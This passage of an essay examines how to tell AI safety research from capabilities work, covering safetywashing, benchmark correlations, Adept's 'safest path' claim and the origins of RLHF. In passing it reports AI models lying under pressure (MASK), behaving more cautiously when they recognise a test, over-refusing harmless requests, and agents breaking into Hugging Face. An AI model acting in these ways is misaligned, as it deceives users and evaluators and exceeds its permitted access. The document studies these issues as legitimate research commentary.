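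Hendrycks and Mazeika would be suspicious of the instruction-following half of the paper. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on what users like across summaries, answers and code can simply make it more capable. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with a chess program. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable. Refusals are easier to defend as safety work, since customers rarely pay extra for them.

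Under a definition by effect, the paper therefore counts as safety research only if the company reports measurements of both its safety goal and general capabilities. Outsiders can repeat these measurements, which is much better than guessing at intentions. But the company chooses the tests, so it could report only the capability tests on which its method made no difference, or save the instruction-following results for another paper. It could also train the chatbot to refuse anything that mentions chemicals. Refusals would go up and scores on chemistry questions would go down. Both changes would make the balance between safety and capabilities look better, even though the chatbot would be worse for chemistry students.

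In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can classify research by its effects. Discoveries often have uses nobody predicted. For example, techniques for supervising very capable models can catch misbehaviour but also produce better training data. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended the development of RLHF.

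Ngo would instead call research "alignment" to the extent that it focuses on rare worst-case failures and on how a model thinks, rather than on its average performance and outward behaviour. Ngo's grid places RLHF next to scaling up models, the central example of capabilities work. The chatbot method would presumably be there too.

These objections apply most strongly to forecasts. Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly ask for measurements on existing models, which a team can make without predicting how others will use its method. However, a good result today is weak evidence about the long run, which is what most worries the people who would use this definition.

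### Topic

The Emerging Technology Observatory tracks AI research for the public and needed a rule that software could apply to a very large number of papers. It counts a paper as safety research if the paper is mainly about making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This normally includes work on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, most research on privacy, and the use of AI against problems outside AI systems, such as crime.

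ETO's staff assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that nobody intends a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. Without this assumption, the phrase "intended job" might seem to let companies decide for themselves what is safe. Under it, a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates is malfunctioning, even if the lender profits from it.

ETO's *Documentation* explains how the definition became a classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of judgements matched 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, 69 of which were based on keywords, text patterns or dates, and trained a model on the labels these rules generated. When ETO tested the model against the staff's judgements, 73% of the papers the model flagged were safety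 research, and it found 80% of all the safety papers.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, while Silva found 2,182 in a similar span. The totals aren't directly comparable because Silva searched only ten conferences. Silva also used a deliberately narrow definition, which puts fairness and ordinary reliability in other categories, and calls such definitions a design choice.

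Companies easily qualify as part of the field. ETO's *AI safety* page credits Microsoft with 326 articles from 2019 to 2024, IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. Robert Bosch, better known for car parts and home appliances, has 93.

The chatbot paper would probably count, since ETO includes alignment with human intentions. But one of ETO's rules of thumb might exclude it, because papers that present benchmark gains as the main evidence of their value are less likely to qualify. The classifier needs very little information, so a company can influence the result by changing a few words in the abstract, such as by replacing "customer satisfaction" with "alignment with human intent". ETO can mostly ignore this, because nobody gets paid for appearing in its statistics. If a funder used the same classifier to screen applications, many applicants would soon add alignment language to their abstracts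 to get funding.

### Standing

Many people seem to reason as if safety research is whatever safety people do, though hardly anyone argues for this in writing. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people arguing over whether a lab's work is alignment or capabilities often want to know "is x a good person for doing this research?"

People who measure the field by listing its organisations also rely on those organisations' standing. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* asked why it included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and said there was a case for including all of them or none. The author promised to add more labs to one of the lists, and said that the staff numbers for some organisations that also do other work were guesses at how many people there worked on safety.

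Defining AI safety research by whether the researchers belong to the established field would now exclude most of it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) classified papers at three leading conferences by topic, then searched the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but even allowing for that, more than four fifths of the 2026 papers had no visible connection to the established field.

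Reputation is still useful evidence, because a known researcher has a record to inspect and something to lose, but readers can give it too much weight. *Pandora's Box* recounts an experiment in which a University of Innsbruck team sent reviewers the same economics paper with different authors named. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written it with a little-known former student. Reviewers gave the highest marks to the version that named only Smith.

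*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) found much less status bias when 4,147 scientists rated abstracts with different universities and countries attached. A famous person may impress reviewers more than a famous university does. If so, the Innsbruck result is more worrying for AI safety, where funders and researchers often know one another personally.

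A test of standing would pass the chatbot company's paper if its founders came from Redwood Research and fail the identical paper if they were strangers. Faking standing takes more effort than editing an abstract, but a company with money can hire a respected researcher or host some fellows. Founders who earned standing through safety work may also keep it for years after they move on to something else.

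### Should motive matter?

An aim is different from a motive. The chatbot company may aim to reduce harmful answers only because it wants to avoid the cost of lawsuits. Under the Safety Conception, only the aim matters, so this paper qualifies just as it would if the founders were motivated by concern for humanity.

Motive does give readers a reason to doubt results, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reported in 2012 that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body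 of Medical Science* describes Cochrane's 2017 update, which covered more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same conclusion as earlier reviews.

Some of this gap may be innocent, because a sensible company pays for large trials of drugs that already look promising. The pattern also isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of surgical research, of which five found the effect and six did not. More troublingly, the same paper notes that industry-funded studies in the 2012 review scored no worse than others on risk of bias, but their conclusions sometimes went beyond their data, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

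The chatbot company should therefore face harder questions than a university would, including whether it ran other tests and left them out, and whether it will let an outsider try to break the refusals. If the method holds up, the company's motive is no longer a reason to doubt that it works.

Excluding the paper because of the motive behind it is much harder to justify. If the field refuses to read it, other developers lose a sound method for refusing harmful requests. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider research teams that claim the purest motivations and so believe they must race to build powerful AI first. The two doubt that such a lead would last, and think the resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research. If good intentions don't make capabilities work count as safety research, it seems inconsistent to exclude safety work because its motives are selfish.

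Exclusion can be reasonable when the decision concerns the company rather than its paper. A grant supports future work, and a company that cares about refusals only because of lawsuits may drop the work once the legal risk falls. A grantmaker can turn the company down, or pay only for results, and still cite the paper. Any recognition helps the company recruit, but the field can limit this effect by praising the method without praising the company.

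### One term, several meanings

Perhaps the field doesn't need to choose a definition. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that AI safety is a "boundary object", something that different groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989 in a study of a Californian zoology museum, where amateur collectors and professional scientists used the same specimens for different purposes.

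Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as a matter of audits, discrimination and unintended harm in ordinary use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mostly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet the standards of either document and fail those of the other, yet supporters of each could say they favoured AI safety.

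This vagueness makes cooperation easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei, ByteDance, governments and universities. It covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for research that does both, and competing companies could hardly have agreed to anything stricter. According to a note to the glossary, other authors use different definitions, and the ones given apply only to that document.

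Vagueness also hides disagreements. Wang gives the example of American restrictions on chip exports. They are mostly about competition with China, but politicians can also present them as a safety measure, which draws attention away from any risk that the rivalry itself creates. Researchers have a milder version of this problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that subfields that share terms often differ in motivation and scope.

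The same institution can also change what it means by "safety." Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that leading AI companies' safety frameworks are really about security too, because they enforce limits the developer chose and don't show that the overall risk is acceptable.

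A loose definition of "safety" is fine for a conference, where the worst outcome is confusion, but it works less well for awarding grants. A chatbot company may use the word to mean fewer embarrassing outputs, while a donor takes it to mean preventing human extinction. Both uses are correct, so the donor has to ask which harm the company's method reduces, and by how much.

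## Can measurement separate safety work from capabilities work?

Suppose the company with the new chatbot method reports a higher score on a well-known safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If more capable models nearly always score higher on that benchmark, the company could have got the same result by training a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked popular safety benchmarks for this problem and found it in around half of them. The title means presenting work as contributing more to safety than it does. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and he and Mazeika had already argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

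The method is good at finding benchmarks on which a company could improve its score without doing anything specifically for safety. It is much less useful for judging whether a given project is safety work.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started by making two tables, one for 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and one for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Each row was a model and each column was one of twelve general capability benchmarks, such as school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and a broad test of academic knowledge (MMLU).

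A ten-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another, so the researchers first standardised each column. If xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j, the standardised score is

zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − mean of column j) / (standard deviation of column j).

Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The next step turns twelve scores into one. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win.) The winning list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁. If B is the standardised table, then

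capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

With only two tests that have a positive correlation r, the first principal component weights them equally and captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance, or 90% if r is 0.8. With the twelve real tests, it captured 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so most of the difference between models lies along a single scale from weak to strong. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and are meaningful only relative to one another.

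On LessWrong, a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) asked why the researchers hadn't simply averaged the tests. adamk replied that the component gives more weight to tests that better discriminate between models, but suspected that averages would lead to very similar results, which seems likely. The base models' capability scores also had a rank correlation of 96.5% with the computing used to train them, so the scores probably don't just reflect the researchers' choice of twelve tests.

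Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the capabilities correlation. This is Spearman's rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. It compares only the order of the models. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n models have no ties,

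ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with five models, in which rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On benchmark A, only the top two models swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark B, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A company can probably improve its score on A by training a more capable model, but that would not improve its score on B.

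### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. For comparison, they note that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that the chat models' capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities falls in this range looks like one more capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

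The 40% cut-off doesn't come from any theory, but it is sensible. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is larger, because eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and presumably share much of their training.

Even a plain capability test can have a correlation below the SAT figure. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had a correlation of only 61.5% with the chat models' capability score, even though it was one of the benchmarks used to construct that score. A middling correlation therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark measures something other than ability.

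### Results by area

These are some of the 2024 results, in per cent. A positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1 | – |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8 | −65.6 |
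| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| Supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 | −31.6 |
| Resisting misuse | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5 | −92.5 |

Researchers commonly used the two preference benchmarks to evaluate alignment. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Both benchmarks mostly measure intelligence, which fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's suspicions about user preferences. The Arena's figure of 62.1% is almost the same as MATH's.

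By 2026 the link looked even closer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models between Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests. The models and the capability measure both differ from those of 2024, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But researchers now openly use the Arena as a capability test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous behaviour, used the Arena rating as its measure of general capability and found almost no correlation between that rating and safety (about 0.10).

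The results for ethics depend on whether a test measures what a model knows or what it does. ETHICS tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and more capable models know more about those norms, as they do about most things. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer, and the more capable models did this more often. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction only tentatively, because they think such distinctions are of little use until somebody measures how test scores correlate with capabilities.

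Their best evidence for this view is adversarial robustness, the ability to cope with inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers had given similar reasons for thinking that all robustness tests measured something separate from intelligence. Scores on ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, correlated at 81.5% with chat models' capability. For the three jailbreak tests, in which an attacker tries to get a model to break its rules, the correlations ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%.

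Calibration shows how the choice of formula can decide the result. A calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts. If c is the model's stated confidence and p(c) is how often it is right at that confidence, they are

E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))].

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but the second part is 0.09 for the 90% model and 0.24 for the 60% model, so the more knowledgeable model gets the better (lower) Brier score. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation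 was 20.1%. It rose to 47.9%, above the paper's cut-off, when the questions were about everyday physics instead.

TruthfulQA has a similar flaw. A model can get one of its 817 questions about popular misconceptions wrong either because it doesn't know the answer or because it is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt by the same group to fix this, tests the two separately. It first gives a model a reason to lie about a fact, such as a request to write a press statement. It then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish the model's belief, and counts a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with more accurate beliefs (87.3%) but less honesty (−59.9%). A company could have advertised the gain in accuracy as progress on truthfulness while its models lied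 more.

### What a high correlation leaves open

adamk and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from all this. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, safety researchers should leave it to capabilities researchers and work on problems that will persist. For a field with few people this is attractive advice, but it goes further than the correlations do.

A rank correlation doesn't measure how safe the best model is. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, give dangerous answers to 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of questions about drug doses. The rank correlation between capability and safety is perfect, but the best model still answers one question in twenty dangerously, which could poison somebody. A hospital that wants to use a model this year can't wait for the next one, and the trend may stop. The paper also warns that a benchmark with a high correlation may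 fail to capture the ways in which safety and capability could diverge.

A benchmark's correlation with capabilities may also be the result of safety work. The reader who asked about averages, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that their developers may have had more safety research to draw on. In that case, a benchmark would correlate highly with capabilities partly because safety researchers had succeeded. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge useful for making weapons. If developers of the strongest models learned to remove this knowledge, WMDP's correlation would turn from strongly negative to positive, and the benchmark would start to look like a tool for safetywashing.

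adamk largely agreed that the correlations depend on which models and capability tests the researchers choose, and claimed only that they were a practical starting point. adamk even described the ideal as a way of training models in which every safety property improves with capability. So the field should want high correlations in the long run, while treating them as a warning about any particular benchmark today.

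The size of the improvement matters too. Imagine that five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety test, in order of capability. The correlation is again perfect, but no company could sell a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough. One diagram in the 2024 paper accordingly says that a benchmark suits safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a steep slope. The writer nostalgebraist complained that the paper never explains the slope. For an ordinary straight-line fit,

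slope = r × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores),

where r is the ordinary correlation, so the slope adds only information about how much scores vary. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation directly, and adamk agreed that this would be a more natural description. If scores hardly vary among models of very different ability, a method that raises them by ten points has probably done something that extra capability would not.

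### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues accept that a low capabilities correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found other problems. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, and 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which count minor and severe failures equally.

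Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues cite Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a sample of real conversations, hateful requests were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. Multiplying the share of requests the model didn't refuse by how common they were suggests that it would answer hateful requests about six times as often as requests about self-harm, despite the similar refusal rates.

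Ren and colleagues don't worry about WMDP's −87.5% correlation with capabilities because it means that no company can make its model look safer on that test by making it smarter. But because the correlation is strongly negative rather than low, WMDP still measures capability almost as closely as QuALITY does, with higher scores going to less capable models. A company could get an excellent score by releasing a model that knows very little about anything.

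The choice of models can also determine whether a correlation is low. Ren and colleagues write that their results are generally similar for chat and base models, but some differ. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks was −31.4% for chat models and −79.2% for base models, perhaps because base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones are better at complying.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. The ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 across twenty. A researcher who tested only the first nine would have dismissed this measure as a capability test.

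The scoring rule mattered just as much. On the same twenty models, a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. R-Judge's official score, called F1, ignores correctly identified safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π),

or 0.690 for R-Judge, where π is 0.527. Five of the 21 real models did worse than this.

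### Newer models and newer statistics

The 2024 results are now mostly out of date as a guide to particular models. Ren and colleagues relied on open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 because closed ones didn't work with some of their software. GPT-4o, which they added in an appendix, clearly outperformed every open model in the study.

Their main finding has held up better. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and dropped eight whose rankings they didn't trust. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

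One of their examples is BBQ, a bias benchmark. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

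They also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format explained more of the agreement between tests than a shared subject did. This complicates using correlations to separate safety work from capabilities work. Many of the capability tests in the 2024 study were multiple choice, and so was its main version of TruthfulQA. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation between truthfulness and capabilities fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. However, a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment. When the score also required an informative answer, the correlation rose to 72.9%, so the format explains only a small part of TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities.

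The single capability score is a simplification too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis that found a second important component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and maths. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that principal component analysis, unlike some related methods, isn't a model that data can refute. It always produces a first component, whether or not that component reflects general capability. The score's close link with training compute is some reassurance, at least for the models of 2024.

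A single score describes safety much less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The first two were almost unrelated.

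Other groups also found that safety benchmarks rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four benchmarks for AI systems that act on their own. The four rankings had a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, of 0.10. Identical rankings would score 1, and four random rankings would average 0.25. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' code and nine of the benchmarks with low or negative capabilities correlations. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, most were only weakly correlated with one another.

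Resisting a jailbreak and avoiding racial stereotypes are different things, so this disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. But a researcher who sets aside every test of capability is then left with tests of several properties, which may conflict. A company can pick whichever test its model does well on and call the result "safety".

Capability gains still don't improve every kind of safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, scored 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

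### Judging a project

Ren and colleagues sometimes judge research by the benchmarks it uses. One example is scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Because two of its benchmarks, GPQA and QuALITY, turned out to be capability tests, they conclude that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of making models more capable.

Some may be, but the correlations can't establish it. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, created to study how human experts could get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. What matters in such an experiment is how often the human supervisor ends up with the right answer, but Ren and colleagues measured how often the model answers correctly on its own.

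The same goes for methods that researchers test on one model at a time. A team can apply its method to a fixed model and see whether the Brier score improves while accuracy stays the same. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in this setting, but they worry that people won't keep to such controlled comparisons. Early research on distorted images used measures that controlled for general ability, and later papers moved away from them. This is a good argument about public leaderboards, where anybody can enter a bigger model. It applies less to a grantmaker, who can refuse to pay until the team supplies the controlled comparison.

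Correlations are even weaker evidence about researchers' honesty. The 2024 paper suggests that safetywashing happens because work by safety teams is called safety work by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. All three causes are plausible, but the paper has no data on anyone's reasons. When the TruthfulQA benchmark was new, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more popular misconceptions. A researcher who chose it then had good reason to think that scale would not solve the problem. This turned out to be wrong for later models, but that does not make the choice dishonest.

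The chatbot company's method improved both instruction-following and refusals, and the 2024 figures at least suggest more reason to be suspicious of the first gain. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, had a 57.8% correlation with chat models' capability, so a better model might well have brought much of that gain anyway. For refusing plainly harmful requests, the correlation was −18.2%. More capable chat models were no better at this, so the company probably did something specific to raise its refusal rate.

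A chatbot that refuses more harmful requests may also be refusing more harmless ones. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models tended to do both, with correlations of around −0.7 between scores on the two kinds of test. A company should therefore test the old and new versions of its chatbot on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and general capabilities, preferably with tests that an outsider has chosen.

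A chatbot might also behave more cautiously when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by instructing models to be extra careful on only some of the questions, then looked for patterns of answers that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give. They caught at least 80% of these cases. However, they had set the detection threshold to also flag one ordinary model in ten, so a funder would need to investigate further before accusing anyone.

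## Which companies have presented capabilities work as safety research?

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" on LessWrong in 2022, before Ren and colleagues set out to measure it. Scholl modelled it on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's main example of greenwashing was Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that the source was a book obviously hostile to the company.

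The butterflies still benefit. Scholl thinks hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good too, and that some of the people who put up the signs sincerely care about water. So a company can greenwash without lying, by claiming more credit than it deserves for the good it does. Scholl expected the same in AI alignment because the field was attracting money and attention, which gave more people a reason to make their projects look relevant to it.

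The word may be older. One of Scholl's readers, who had worked in AI ethics, remembered hearing it a lot in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Such conversations leave little trace, so the date is hard to check.

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka Vaintrob listed some tactics companies can use. A company can focus on whichever theory of safety is most convenient. It can say "safety" when it means something else the public wants, such as a chatbot that isn't hateful. It can set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob also included promoting the idea that safety concerns are crazy, which seems out of place, since a company that ridicules a concern gains less from appearing to share it.

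Vaintrob thought several groups suffer. People who want to help become confused about what matters, like someone who worries about the climate and concentrates on reusing hotel towels. Some take jobs at a harmful company, or invest in it, because they believe its claims about itself. The public feels safer than it is and prepares less. And a company that already gets credit for being safe has less reason to pay for actual safety work.

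One reader objected to the comparison with greenwashing because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader said people could therefore use the term "safety-washing" to attack those who prefer a different approach. The reader argued that a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy, and works on preventing harm from existing systems, is making AI safer and ought to be able to say so. Vaintrob mostly agreed, but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to farm animals is as clear as the reader implied.

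### What an accuser has to show

The objection is a good reason to ask for evidence before using the word. Anyone making the accusation should be able to say what safety benefit the company claimed, what the work changed, and what the researchers had reason to know at the time.

Companies often claim less than their critics remember, so the exact wording matters. An outsider can test a modest claim like "This method reduces harmful answers", but "This is the safest way to build general intelligence" needs far more evidence because it compares a project with every alternative. An assessment of the work should cover its effects on capabilities and sales as well as on safety. It should also judge each claim by what the people making it could have known at the time.

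A company is deceiving people if it claims a safety benefit that it knows doesn't exist. If it didn't know, but could easily have found out and had good commercial reasons not to look, it has probably deceived itself. A team can also truthfully report that its method makes AI safer while another department sells the same method. That work has two uses but is still honest, even if the team's forecasts turn out to be wrong.

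People can deceive themselves even without a profit motive. Another of Scholl's readers had left a well-paid job to become a trainee in the European Parliament, working on AI policy. The trainee later realised that they had been trying to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with at best a strained idea of how it would make AI safer. Most people the trainee met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes.

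### Adept and the "safest path"

Scholl's example from AI was a new company that planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to use every API in the world. (An API is an interface through which one program gives instructions to another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl didn't name it, but the description fits Adept, a startup that launched in spring 2022 with $65 million from investors.

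As Scholl understood the argument, training models to operate software involves collecting feedback about people's preferences, which helps with alignment. The second part of the argument was that people often want AI to act in the physical world, which is easier for a system that can use all the APIs. Scholl had read only the company's website and accepted that there might be more to the argument. In this version, the point about acting in the world is a reason to buy the product, and only the point about feedback has much to do with safety.

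Adept's first model, *ACT-1* (2022), was plainly a capabilities project. It was a large transformer that used a Chrome extension to observe web pages and then click, type and scroll to carry out requests, such as a job in the sales software Salesforce that might otherwise take more than ten clicks. Adept defined general intelligence as the ability to do anything a human can do in front of a computer, and presented the model as its first step toward that.

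The company also acknowledged that such systems could cause harm if people misused them or if they were "misaligned with user preferences". It planned to collect human feedback on a large scale, judge its models by how well they satisfied users, and deploy them in careful stages. Adept does not seem to have replied to Scholl directly, so this is the closest thing to a defence. The plan is reasonable for a software company, but it is weak support for the word "safest", and in this announcement the company called its approach only "a practical path". A model that satisfies its users more often is a better product, but Adept offered no measurement to show that its approach was also less dangerous than other routes to general intelligence.

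Adept's founders knew how to advance capabilities. David Luan, the chief executive, had helped ship GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before leading Google's work on giant models, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the transformer. It is less clear that the founders had reason to doubt their claim about safety. Vaswani told Fortune (2022) that Adept's software would learn from human feedback as well as from existing text, and many alignment researchers were also working on human feedback at the time.

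Adept's "safest" was an overclaim, but self-deception explains it at least as well as dishonesty does. The claim looks worse since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were dangerous because they could operate computers so well, but nobody at Adept had seen anything like that four years earlier.

### RLHF, from alignment research to product

The case against RLHF matters more, because RLHF worked. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores it gives to answers A and B, the usual assumption is that

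P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means A wins about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula applies equally to safety and usefulness, so an answer's score goes up whether people prefer it because it is harmless or because the code in it runs.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how RLHF began as alignment research. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have humans judge its actions by their likely consequences. This approach would eventually have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI could turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond. Most machine learning researchers weren't interested in these problems because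 they thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical. Christiano wanted to show that it was practical so that people would start working on these problems.

At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using artificial feedback in his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The project went surprisingly well. An early attempt to use the method on language models did not go well, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Irving hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and the team refined RLHF until it looked ready for production. Some members, led by Ryan Lowe, then began applying it to products.

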